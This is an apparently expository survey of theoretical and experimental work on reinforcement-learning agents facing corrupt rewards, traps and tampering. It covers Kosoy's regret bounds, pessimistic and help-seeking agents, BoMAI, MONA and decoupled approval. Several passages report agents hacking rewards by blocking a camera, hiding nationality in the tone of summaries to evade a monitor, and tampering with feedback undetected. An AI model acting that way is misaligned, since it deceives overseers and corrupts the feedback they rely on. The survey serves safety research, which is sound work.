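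Kosoy sets δ to (1−γ)^(1/4) and T to (1−γ)^(−1/4), so a horizon of 160,000 steps gives δ = 0.05 and T = 20. For ten hypotheses and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a limit of 2.303 / (0.05 × 0.0380), or about 1,210 delegations to the advisor. That is about one step in 130 over the horizon. With these settings, the limit stays the same however long the agent runs. Setting a horizon sixteen times as long only doubles the number of delegations.

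The figure applies only to an idealised agent that learns the truth whenever it would otherwise have discarded the true hypothesis. The probability that the real agent behaves differently is at most (N−1)δ, which is 0.45 here. Reducing this bound to 0.045 requires a δ of 0.005, which under Kosoy's settings corresponds to a horizon of 1.6 billion steps. The limit is then about 12,100 delegations, or one step in 132,000.

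The 2019 paper gives an explicit formula for each of the four losses, averaged over the hypotheses. The table shows their values for ten hypotheses, two actions, ε = 0.1 and t̄ = 0.8, omitting a constant factor that the theorem does not specify.

| Source of loss | Expression | Horizon of 160,000 | Horizon of 1.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarding the true hypothesis | δN | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| Switching between plans | t̄/T | 0.04 | 0.004 |
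| Following a false hypothesis | √((1−γ)T ln N / δ) | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| Delegating | (1−γ)T ln N (1/ε + number of actions) / δ² | 1.38 | 0.138 |
| Total | | 2.00 | 0.200 |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret per step cannot exceed 1. If the unspecified constant is 1, the bound guarantees nothing at 160,000 steps and becomes informative only at much longer horizons. The agent may still perform well at shorter ones, and in the hallway it needed only one delegation. Delegation accounts for most of the total because the proof uses pessimistic assumptions about it. The proof counts a whole interval as lost whenever the agent delegates, then divides by δ again because the agent may seldom sample the true hypothesis.

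These results concern the altered hypotheses, and a final step applies them to the real environment. Replacing corrupt states with zeros cannot raise the agent's expected reward, because true rewards are never negative, so the agent does at least as well in the real environment as in the altered one. The replacement could otherwise also lower the standard of comparison by removing a better policy that passes through corrupt states. The fourth condition on the advisor prevents this by ensuring that a policy that stays in uncorrupt states achieves the maximum, except for a loss that vanishes as the horizon grows. The regret bound therefore compares the agent with the best of all policies, including those that enter corrupt states.

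### Later versions

The first bound did not show how regret depends on anything except the horizon. Kosoy later worked out the rest, still allowing for corrupt states, and the 2019 paper contains a bound of the same form for environments without them. For every hypothesis, the regret is less than

C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + number of actions) · (t̄ + 1) · (1−γ))^(1/4),

where C is an unspecified constant. The version with corrupt states asks slightly more of the advisor. With a probability above ε, it must take an action that is exactly optimal for all sufficiently long horizons, where the original condition required this only up to the V¹ term. Kosoy does not consider the change substantial.

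The bound is large mainly because of N, the number of hypotheses. Due to the sixth power, ten times as many hypotheses raise the bound more than thirtyfold, although they add little to the number of delegations. With the values from the table and C = 1, the bound falls below 0.1 only at a horizon of about 500 billion steps, partly because it must hold for each hypothesis separately, not just on average. An agent in a complicated world would need far more than ten hypotheses, so the theorem is better read as a proof that such learning is possible than as a forecast of how long it takes.

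The 2019 paper does not discuss corruption, which Kosoy left out for lack of space, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2019). MIRI adds that the guarantee covers the agent's advisor, who cannot cause the agent to enter a corrupt state, and that the protection against traps also covers harmful changes the agent might make to itself.

MIRI mentions another extension that relaxes the assumption Kosoy had called unrealistic. It divides the uncorrupt states into safe ones and dangerous ones, where a catastrophe may strike at any step. The advisor needs to be sane only in the safe states, and in the dangerous ones it may lose some long-run value. In Kosoy's example, reaching safety requires carrying out the correct plan of n binary digits. The advisor recognises the correct plan when it sees it and hardly ever carries out a wrong one, but it composes plans at random. For n = 40, it would need about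 2⁴⁰ steps, or a trillion, to find the plan, while a catastrophe strikes about once every hundred million steps, so on its own it almost certainly fails. The agent can write out the plan that is correct under one of its hypotheses, then delegate to see whether the advisor carries it out. As n grows, the agent's chance of catastrophe approaches zero, while the advisor's approaches one. The method treats corrupt states much as before, so the agent outperforms its advisor but still isn't allowed to enter them.

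Kosoy has since sketched a different way of representing corruption, intended for people whose preferences change. Each state has its own reward function, which assigns values to every state. When the agent visits a state, it learns how that state's reward function values earlier states. Kosoy finds this more elegant than labelling states corrupt or measuring corruption on a single scale, and suggests treating the problem as a game in which a different player chooses the action in each state. A solution would be a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own. No state has to count as worthless under this approach, but the sketch does not include a regret bound.

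Kosoy's main research has moved on to other problems, and none of the work described here returns to the absorbing-state construction. *The learning-theoretic agenda status 2023* describes a newer proposal, Physicalist Superimitation, in which the agent is meant to learn a user's values and act on them. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy presents it as a candidate for a method that researchers could prove safe from clear assumptions. Kosoy's list of recent work includes regret bounds for decisions under models that allow a set of probabilities. The *Conference Program* of a 2026 meeting on learning theory lists a talk on predictions that may name several answers at once.

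*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also studies agents that ask for help, and proves that their average regret can approach zero in environments with irreversible mistakes. Its guarantee depends on standard measures of how complex a class of policies is, whereas Kosoy's depends on the number of hypotheses.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory Kosoy has worked on, an agent need not assign a single probability to every hypothesis, and it judges each action by its worst expected result. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a related experiment, which tests such an agent on a simple choice problem with traps. The agent has ordinary probabilities for the payoffs but none for whether its world is safe or risky. It matches or outperforms agents that assign a probability to every hypothesis when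 the world is risky, but its regret is substantially higher in relatively safe worlds because it keeps guarding against a danger that is rarely present.

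## Other agents built to stay out of corrupt states

Kosoy's agent stays out of corrupt states because its hypotheses specify which states are corrupt. Other designs don't use such labels, but some of them still assign zero reward to anything beyond the boundary, which works only on the right reward scale.

### Pessimism about anything new

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent for designers who cannot define every outcome they want to avoid. The agent holds a large collection of world-models. Each one predicts observations and rewards from the whole history, so the agent can cope with an environment in which no situation ever repeats exactly. It gives every model a probability, updates these by Bayes' rule, and repeats the following procedure at each step:

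1. It keeps the most probable models, just enough of them for their combined probability to exceed a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It scores each plan by its expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that plan, and picks the plan with the highest score.
3. If even this plan scores 0, the agent lets a mentor, who plays the same part as Kosoy's advisor, choose the action.
4. Otherwise it defers only some of the time. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and defers if the mentor's expected reward in that world beats the agent's own score by a random margin.

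The safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as the robot stepping into the shower. For every event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, the agent's collection of models includes a twin of the true model, which matches the real world exactly until the event occurs and then predicts a reward of 0 forever. The twin contains the same absorbing state as Kosoy's altered hypotheses, but nobody has to specify the event. Until the event happens, the twin fits the evidence as well as the true model does, so experience cannot lower its probability relative to the true model. While the agent keeps the twin among its models, an action that triggers the event scores 0, so the agent does something else or defers.

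Suppose a mentor has led the robot between the kitchen and the garden for a year. The robot has received a reward of 0.8 on every visit to the garden, so it can rule out any model in which entering the garden ends all reward. It can't rule out the same kind of model for the shower, because nobody has gone in. A sufficiently pessimistic robot therefore stays out of the shower, even though nobody has told it anything about sensors. For the same reason, it won't open a new cupboard until the mentor has opened one.

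The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most (1−β)/w, where w is the twin's initial probability. If w is 0.001, a β of 0.95 gives a bound of 50, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. To bring the bound down to 1%, the designers must set β to 0.99999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, since the probabilities of the true model and its twin may be much higher by the time the agent takes over.

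In the long run, the agent earns at least as much as the mentor, and its probability of deferring approaches zero. It can also earn more. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, the agent learns to favour the action worth 1. However, Cohen and Hutter give no convergence rates, and computing the agent's choices is infeasible unless the collection of models is very simple.

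The protection also ends the first time the event occurs. If the mentor takes the robot into the shower even once and the sensor reads 1, that reading rules out the twin, and the theorem no longer provides any assurance that the robot will stay out. The agent's performance guarantee is likewise stated in terms of observed reward. So this design, like Kosoy's, needs a mentor who avoids corrupt states.

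### Asking for help with unfamiliar cases

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), the agent receives an input each round and either acts or asks a mentor, whose answer it follows. It does not assign probabilities to world-models. The payoff is the probability of getting through the round without a catastrophe. The agent never observes this payoff, so a faulty reward sensor cannot mislead it. But the mentor follows one fixed policy throughout, so the model does not cover a mentor who becomes corrupt.

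The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of its payoffs. The standard goal in learning theory, that the average loss per round approach zero, is too weak here because an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each round has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand rounds. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's overall chance of survival minus the agent's, and they want this difference to approach zero.

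The agent also needs a reason to apply the mentor's answer for one input to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that when the agent does this, its payoff falls short of the mentor's by at most a constant L times the distance between the two inputs. They prove that, even under this assumption, any agent whose share of rounds spent asking approaches zero has worst-case regret approaching 1, the largest possible value.

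Their proof can be illustrated with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions carries no risk and the other is slightly risky, and an agent can't infer which is safe from what it learned in other sections. The risk peaks in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so it changes gradually, as the assumption requires. With L = 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000. An agent that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the others. Over a million rounds, it makes about 450,000 mistakes and survives with a probability of roughly 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to survive.

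The agent can succeed if it knows a limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. Plaut and colleagues measure the size of this class by its VC or Littlestone dimension, which must be finite. In the VC case, the inputs must also be somewhat random. To limit the number of mistakes, their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, lowers the weight when the candidate disagrees with the mentor, and usually follows a candidate drawn according to these weights. It asks for help at random intervals. To limit how bad each mistake can be, it also asks whenever the proposed action is unfamiliar, meaning that the mentor has never taken it for a sufficiently similar input.

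Over T rounds, with inputs described by n numbers, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows no faster than T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. For a million rounds and n = 1, these expressions give a regret of 0.01 and 100,000 questions. For n = 10, they give a regret of 0.52 and about 720,000 questions, so the mentor would answer in 72% of rounds. These are upper limits, and the algorithm may need less help in practice. But a robot with a camera receives far more than ten numbers at a time, so the guarantee would take effect only over extremely long horizons.

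In this model, the agent's only task is to survive as reliably as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues ended by asking whether an agent could also earn high rewards in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, the 2025 paper mentioned in the previous section, concluded that it could.

### A room whose door ends the episode

A physical barrier can mark the boundary instead. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) place their agent, BoMAI, on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The operator reads the agent's text and types in replies, along with rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, and the agent maximises only the current episode's reward. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves,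 and the agent receives 0 for every remaining step. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version, keeps this rule.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the operator gives a reward of 0.8 for each. If the agent persuades the operator to leave after step 60, it loses 32 in reward. The episode's rewards are then final, so the agent gains nothing from what the operator does outside. It would have no reason to seize control of the outside world, even if it knew how.

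The agent has to believe this, though, and its experience may not show whether it is true. The computer stores past rewards in its memory, which somebody could alter later. If nobody has done so, a model in which the reward is the number in memory predicts everything as well as a model in which the reward is the number the operator typed. An agent using the memory model might try to trick the operator into starting a process outside that would eventually change the stored number.

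Cohen and colleagues address this by setting the agent's initial probabilities so that each extra unit of memory a model uses during an episode reduces its probability by a fixed factor. The true model can leave the outside world frozen until the episode ends. They therefore assume that it needs less memory than any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the current reward. Under this assumption, the probability that the agent eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1 as the penalty becomes more severe. As a proof of concept, they looked at programs that scored above the median on a public leaderboard of learning tasks and found that memory use rose with the size of the environment.

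Like the pessimistic agent, BoMAI learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor while needing the mentor less and less. The theorem guarantees that the agent's models eventually become harmless, but it does not limit how many episodes this may take. BoMAI also requires far too much computation to run, since it has to simulate the whole world under many models.

The room does not protect the operator from the agent. BoMAI earns the most reward by giving answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this failure tolerable because the operators can try again, for example by asking in a later episode for the best argument against the previous proposal. Their barrier removes the reward for interfering outside the room, but the observed reward can still exceed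 the true reward inside it.

### Planning one step ahead

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the agent's horizon further, normally to a single step. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent chooses the action that maximises

immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Any long-term plan the agent learns must therefore come from the overseer's foresight, because later rewards do not affect the choice.

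The method is meant to prevent reward hacking that takes several steps, such as disabling a sensor and then exploiting its failure. Farquhar and colleagues tested it in Camera Dropbox, a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 at every step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent should score only once. But the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. If the intended route took 10 steps, it would yield 0.90, while a 30-step route that blocked the camera would yield 1.70.

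The agent learned to block the camera only when its horizon was longer than one step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the original team's released data on neural-network agents. In 91.5% of cases, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. For MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%.

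These figures come from nearly ideal approval, which Farquhar and colleagues calculated from a policy that already performed the task properly. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but even with large errors, there was a horizon at which it performed well without any hacking.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA, which doesn't mark any state as forbidden, gives the agent no incentive to influence states or rewards after the current step. They do not prove that the agent will never hack its reward. They explain that this is hard to prove because the first half of a hack may happen to earn immediate reward, and the agent can then discover the rest by chance. The agent also still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

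MONA also does not prevent hacking that takes only one step. For example, walking into the shower immediately raises the robot's reading from 0.8 to 1. A MONA robot goes in unless the overseer's approval is more than 0.2 lower for the shower than for the garden. To keep the robot out, the overseer must already suspect the shower, whereas in Camera Dropbox it only had to see no benefit in moving a box in front of the camera.

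Approval also has to be independent of results. In another experiment, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided on them using only the rewritten text. The team had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision. When they based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. Multi-step hacking returned even though the agent still planned only one step ahead.

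An agent trained with MONA cannot learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's "Move 37", which baffled expert Go players until they saw its effect. They advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking by other means.

### Why the forbidden state must be the worst one

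An absorbing state worth zero repels an agent only if the agent can expect more than zero elsewhere. Suppose the designers of the house robot subtract 1 from every reward but leave the absorbing state at 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the lifetime totals change as follows:

| Where the robot stays | Original reward per step | Original total | Lowered reward per step | Lowered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
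| Kitchen | 0.6 | 60 | −0.4 | −40 |
| Garden | 0.8 | 80 | −0.2 | −20 |
| Absorbing state | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The garden is still better than the kitchen, but the absorbing state is now better than either, so the robot heads for the shower. Subtracting the same amount from every reward is normally harmless because it lowers all totals equally. For that to hold here, the designers would have to lower the absorbing state's reward too, to −1 per step and −100 in total. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't cause this problem, because the absorbing state's reward stays at zero.

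A smaller change can cause trouble later. If the designers subtract 0.7, the garden still gives a reward of 0.1 per step and the robot avoids the shower. But if somebody locks the garden, the best remaining option is the kitchen at −0.1 per step, and the robot again prefers the shower. The designers therefore have to compare the absorbing state with the reward the agent can expect from every uncorrupt state, including those where its options are poor.

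Kosoy avoids the problem by requiring nonnegative rewards. Cohen and Hutter go slightly further and assume that actual rewards never fall below some positive minimum. BoMAI's rewards are also nonnegative, lying between 0 and 1. If they were negative, the rule about the door would backfire, because the agent would do best to get the door opened at the first step.

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a general version of this result for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, and for related agents. The probabilities that AIXI assigns to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies and observes nothing more. They show that such an agent values its options exactly as if death were an absorbing state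 with a reward of 0, even though the model doesn't explicitly include that state.

Whether an agent seeks or avoids death depends on the sign of its rewards. Consider an agent that knows its environment and can choose an action leading to certain, immediate death. It avoids that action if rewards are nonnegative and some other action has a positive value, but chooses it if all rewards are negative. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough to do so, though they note that a suicidal agent would be dangerous in its own way.

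### Learned danger signals

An agent can also try to learn from experience which states to avoid. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) took this approach in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, using neural networks trained by Q-learning. Once such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophe, examples of it become rare in the training data, and the agent tends to drift back towards it.

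Lipton and colleagues added a second network that estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. It trains on equal numbers of states that came shortly before catastrophes and states that did not. The learning algorithm subtracts this probability, multiplied by a fear factor λ, from the value of entering a state. In a simple game where reward increases towards the edge of a cliff, agents with the fear network stopped falling off within 14 runs, while ordinary ones kept falling. In the video game Asteroids, the fear network led to higher scores and fewer deaths. In Seaquest it raised scores, but the agents died about as often as before.

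Their main theorem is compatible with that disappointing result. If the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger, an accurate fear signal lowers the agent's average reward by at most λε. With λ = 0.5, as in the video games, and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.005 per step. The theorem does not limit the number of catastrophes. Kosoy's theorem and Cohen and Hutter's, by contrast, limit the probability of entering the forbidden region at all, if their assumptions hold.

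The fear network also needs catastrophes to learn from, and somebody has to recognise them afterwards. This works in a video game because the agent can start again. In the permanent version of the robot's house, the robot could not recover from its first visit to the shower, so it would have no chance to use what it learned.

Martin and colleagues show that an agent that survives real risks becomes increasingly confident that its environment is safe, because it can never observe its own death. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for a safe world and a world with a 10% risk of death at each step. After surviving 20 steps, it assigns the dangerous world a probability of only 11%, even if it is in that world.

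Later experiments show that a learned signal is hard to judge by its results. In the loan task, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summaries. The agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning soon received almost no penalties, yet its decisions still depended on nationality. The penalty probably did not cause the concealment, since much the same happened when the team accidentally reversed the penalty's sign. Either way, the monitor did not detect this dependence.

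Heath replaced the ideal approval in Camera Dropbox with two learned classifiers, one estimating the probability of intended behaviour and the other the probability of hacking. The reward was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked its reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and Heath ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking may be due more to poor training than to good oversight.

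## Estimating corruption and correcting for it

An agent can avoid corrupt states only if enough healthy ones remain. There may be no healthy states when language models learn mathematics or programming by reinforcement, because the checker that marks their answers can make a mistake on almost any question. A model that treated all such questions as worthless would have almost nothing to learn from. The checker compares an answer with a reference solution or runs a program through tests, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Gupta and Joshi collect measurements of how often checkers make mistakes. Rule-based checkers for mathematics hardly ever accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject between 7% and 14% of correct ones. One audit re-examined 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5% were correct, most of which differed from the reference only in language, formatting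 or notation.

Many of these errors are also mild. A checker that rejects one correct answer in ten still gives correct answers far more reward on average than wrong ones, and people can measure its mistakes by regrading a sample. An agent that avoids states with corrupted rewards can also lose true reward, as it would if showering were worthwhile and only the sensor were broken. By the no-free-lunch theorem, the agent can't learn the true reward from observed rewards alone, so every method of estimation has to assume something about where errors occur or how often.

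### Judging a state from somewhere else

Everitt and colleagues model decoupled feedback by letting the agent observe, at each step, a reward R̂_s(s′) for a randomly chosen state s′ from its current state s. The observation is blank if s offers no information about s′, and in ordinary reinforcement learning it is blank unless s and s′ are the same. A corrupt state may distort everything the agent observes from it, but a healthy state never gives a wrong value. The error therefore depends on where the agent is, not on which state it is learning about, as with a short-circuited sensor.

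This settles the earlier example of two rooms with rewards of 0 or 1, at most one of them corrupt.

| Feedback | Rewards of rooms 1 and 2, observed from room 1 | The same, observed from room 2 | Possible true rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Ordinary | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1 |

With decoupled feedback, the agent observes the same pair of rewards from both rooms. That pair could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt, which the assumption rules out.

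The two observations agreed, which helped. If the second room's reward had looked like 1 from one room and 0 from the other, the agent could not have told which was correct. Everitt and colleagues therefore require that the agent be able to observe each state's reward either from at least one state that the designers have certified as safe or from more than 2q states, where q is the largest number of states that may be corrupt. In the second case, at most q observations can be wrong, so the majority value is always correct. In the robot's house, q is 1 and three rooms are enough. The robot observes a reward of 0 for the shower from the kitchen and from the garden, and a reward of 1 from the shower itself, so it concludes that the shower is worthless.

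If this condition holds and the agent can get from every state to every other, it learns all the true rewards in a finite expected number of steps. With decoupled feedback, the average regret of an agent that treats reward as evidence therefore approaches zero, whereas with only ordinary feedback, two faulty sensors could make it lose almost all the attainable reward.

The proof lets the agent wander at random until it has observed every state from every other, which takes at most

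4D · A^(2D) · S³

steps on average. S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the number of steps that the best route takes between the two states furthest apart. For the house, this gives 972 steps. For a grid of 25 tiles with four directions of movement, it gives about two quadrillion. A random walk covers such a grid much sooner, so the formula shows only that the learning ends. Wandering at random also takes the robot into the shower, which does no lasting harm only if the sensor recovers. A robot that started in a certified room with information about the whole house could stay there until it knew what the shower was worth.

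Whether the condition holds depends on how people give the feedback. A careful laboratory evaluation can cover any situation, and so can stories, which convey what people value and which an agent can hear almost anywhere. An agent that watches a person act learns mainly about states it could soon reach, so it may have too few observations of each one. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, an agent in a certain state always sees the person trying to stay there. The person may want to stay, or may be trying to leave while the agent misperceives the attempt. The agent would see the same thing in either case, and nothing it sees elsewhere helps it decide between the two explanations. It considers corruption less likely, so it stays in that state permanently.

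A majority vote cannot correct an error that all the observations share. A robot's owner who wrongly believes that showers are good for robots will give the same answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues accept that such human misjudgements need a different analysis. The problem also occurs in language-model training. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models acting as judges are worth only about two independent votes, because their errors coincide.

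Some researchers avoid outside judges by having a model answer each question several times and treating its most common answer as correct. In one run, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 training steps, while the observed reward kept rising. A little trusted information prevented this kind of failure, much as a single certified room does in the theorem. One team accepted the majority answer only if a formal proof in the Lean proof checker supported it, and its models scored about as well as models trained on the true answers (for example, an average of 35.40 against 35.56). Another team obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when it chose the problems carefully but not when it picked them at random.

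### Approval for an action not taken

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) brought decoupling to neural networks. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor about the other. The supervisor replies with a number that expresses approval of the action, given its long-term consequences, and the agent adjusts only its tendency to take the action it asked about. If the action it carried out interferes with the feedback, this affects the approval of an independently drawn action.

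Suppose the robot is in the garden and is equally likely to stay, which has an approval of 0.8, or enter the shower, which has an approval of 0. Entering the shower also adds 1 to whatever approval the robot observes next. If the robot always asks about the action it takes, it observes 0.8 for staying and 1 for the shower, so it learns to enter the shower. If it asks about an action chosen independently of the one it takes, half the answers about staying are 0.8 and half are 1.8, for an average of 1.3. The average for the shower is 0.5, so the difference between the two averages is 0.8, the same as the difference between the true approvals.

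Uesato and colleagues prove that this works whenever the corruption adds the same amount to the approval of every action in a given state. On average, the agent then learns exactly as it would from uncorrupted approval. The shower in the original example violates this assumption because it replaces the reading with 1 instead of adding to it. The averages become 0.9 for staying and 0.5 for the shower, so the robot still learns the right preference, but from a weaker signal. In the permanent version of the house, every approval reads 1 after the first shower, and the robot learns nothing more.

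They tested the method in *REALab* (2020), a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two movable blocks encodes the feedback, so an agent can change its feedback by pushing a block. The agent's task was to collect small apples worth 1 each, then unlock a door and take a large apple worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

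| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
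| Direct access to true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Policy gradient, like Q-learning, is a standard way to train a network. The agent with direct access to true rewards gained nothing from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough measure of how often agents move them by accident. Most of the improvement came from learning from approval one step at a time, as MONA later did. These agents still tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but decoupling made this less common.

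Estimating corruption by recognising it can fail when an agent is trained against the detector. The detector, a neural network, caught every instance of tampering by an agent it had not been trained on. But when Uesato and colleagues used it to penalise a new agent during training, that agent learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

The experimental setup favoured decoupled approval in some respects. The approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so it was much more accurate than a human supervisor's would be. *REALab* also acknowledges that its blocks play a smaller part in the task than human contact does in the real world, which makes tampering less likely in the experiments. Each result is an average over only two training runs.

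Researchers training language models have also used one checker to check another. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, a small model that re-examines an answer only when the rule-based checker rejects it. TinyV improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points and added 6% to the time per training step, but nobody has reported how often it accepts wrong answers.

### Rewards that jump too sharply

Mancuso and colleagues need no second source of feedback, because they rely on their rule that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them. Two readings that break this rule are in conflict. The method also requires each corrupt state to have more conflicts with healthy states than any healthy state has with all the others. It then finds the corrupt states as follows:

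1. The algorithm counts the conflicts of each state and sorts the states from most to fewest.
2. It goes down the list and counts each state's conflicts again, this time leaving out states it has already marked.
3. If any conflicts remain, it marks the state as corrupt.
4. It stops at the first state that has none.

In one test environment, a grid of 25 cells, the true reward falls from 10 at the goal in one corner to 6 along the two far edges. The agent starts in the opposite corner. The other two corners are corrupt and give a reading of 11, although their true reward is 6. Distance is measured in moves. Each corrupt corner is one move from a cell that reads 7, and the two cells conflict because their readings differ by 4, which is more than the distance between them. Each corrupt corner conflicts with eight healthy cells, and no healthy cell has more than two conflicts. The algorithm marks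 both corners as corrupt, finds no further conflicts and stops.

The learner then works out what the corrupt readings should have been. The goal is worth 10 and lies four moves from each of these corners, so each corner must be worth at least 6. Each corner also has a neighbouring cell worth 6, so it can be worth at most 7. The learner uses the lower limit, which here equals the true reward, whereas Kosoy's construction would have used 0.

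An ordinary learner went straight to a corrupt corner and stayed there, averaging an observed reward of 73 per episode but a true reward of 48. The corrected learner reached a true reward of 64, as did a learner that saw the true rewards, but it needed 57,000 episodes instead of 31,410, 1.81 times as many. In a second grid, the best route to the goal passed through corrupt cells, which violated a condition of Mancuso and colleagues' optimality theorem. The corrected learner again reached 64, against 48 for the ordinary one, and needed 2.08 times as many episodes as the learner that saw the true rewards. The second result is encouraging because Kosoy's guarantee excludes environments in which the best policy has to enter corrupt states. Mancuso and colleagues attribute the extra episodes mainly to the smaller gap in reward between the best policy and the alternatives, and they warn that the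 episode counts are noisy.

The gap between the lower and upper limits also shows where a supervisor's help would be most valuable. If the agent can ask for the true reward of one state, it can choose the state whose answer would most reduce its possible regret. Mancuso and colleagues suggest this as a way to speed up decoupled feedback but do not test it.

The method's weakness is that somebody has to choose the distances before the agent learns anything. Healthy states conflict with one another if the distances are too small, and corrupt readings pass if they are too large, as the shower's does. Corruption that grows gradually from one state to the next may never produce a conflict.

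### Correcting for known error rates

Designers may know how often a checker errs without knowing which answers it gets wrong. Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. If the errors are otherwise random, a correct answer has an average observed reward of 1 − b and a wrong answer an average of a. The formula

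corrected reward = (observed reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

turns these averages back into 1 and 0. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the denominator is 0.7, so an observed 1 becomes 1.29 and an observed 0 becomes −0.14. A correct answer passes 80% of the time, and 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 is 1. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, and 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 is 0. (These sums use the unrounded values.) No single corrected reward is right, but the average is. The price is a noisier signal. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.5, the corrected rewards are 6 and −4, and the agent needs many answers to see the difference between good and bad ones.

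*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) applies this formula to language models. In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes several answers to the same question and learns from the difference between each answer's reward and the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This calculation cancels the formula's subtraction of a and its division by a constant, so the formula on its own has no effect. The paper therefore either leaves out GRPO's division or divides by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation.

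They first randomly flipped correct marks at known rates, using school mathematics problems and GRPO without the division. The table shows the percentage of problems solved after training.

| Model | a and b | Uncorrected | Corrected | Trained without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 69.40 | 71.17 | 74.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 48.38 | 56.34 | 74.33 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1 and 0.2 | 59.84 | 71.04 | 65.69 |
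| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 and 0.5 | 34.98 | 38.53 | 65.69 |

The correction helped every time, but it cannot have worked only by removing bias, because Llama did better with corrected errors than with no errors. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that it also improves generalisation. It may also help simply by enlarging the learning signal. Once the method subtracts the group average, a cancels out and the correction only multiplies the signal by 1/(1 − a − b), or 1.43 at the lower rates. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe a related correction as effectively a change in learning rate.

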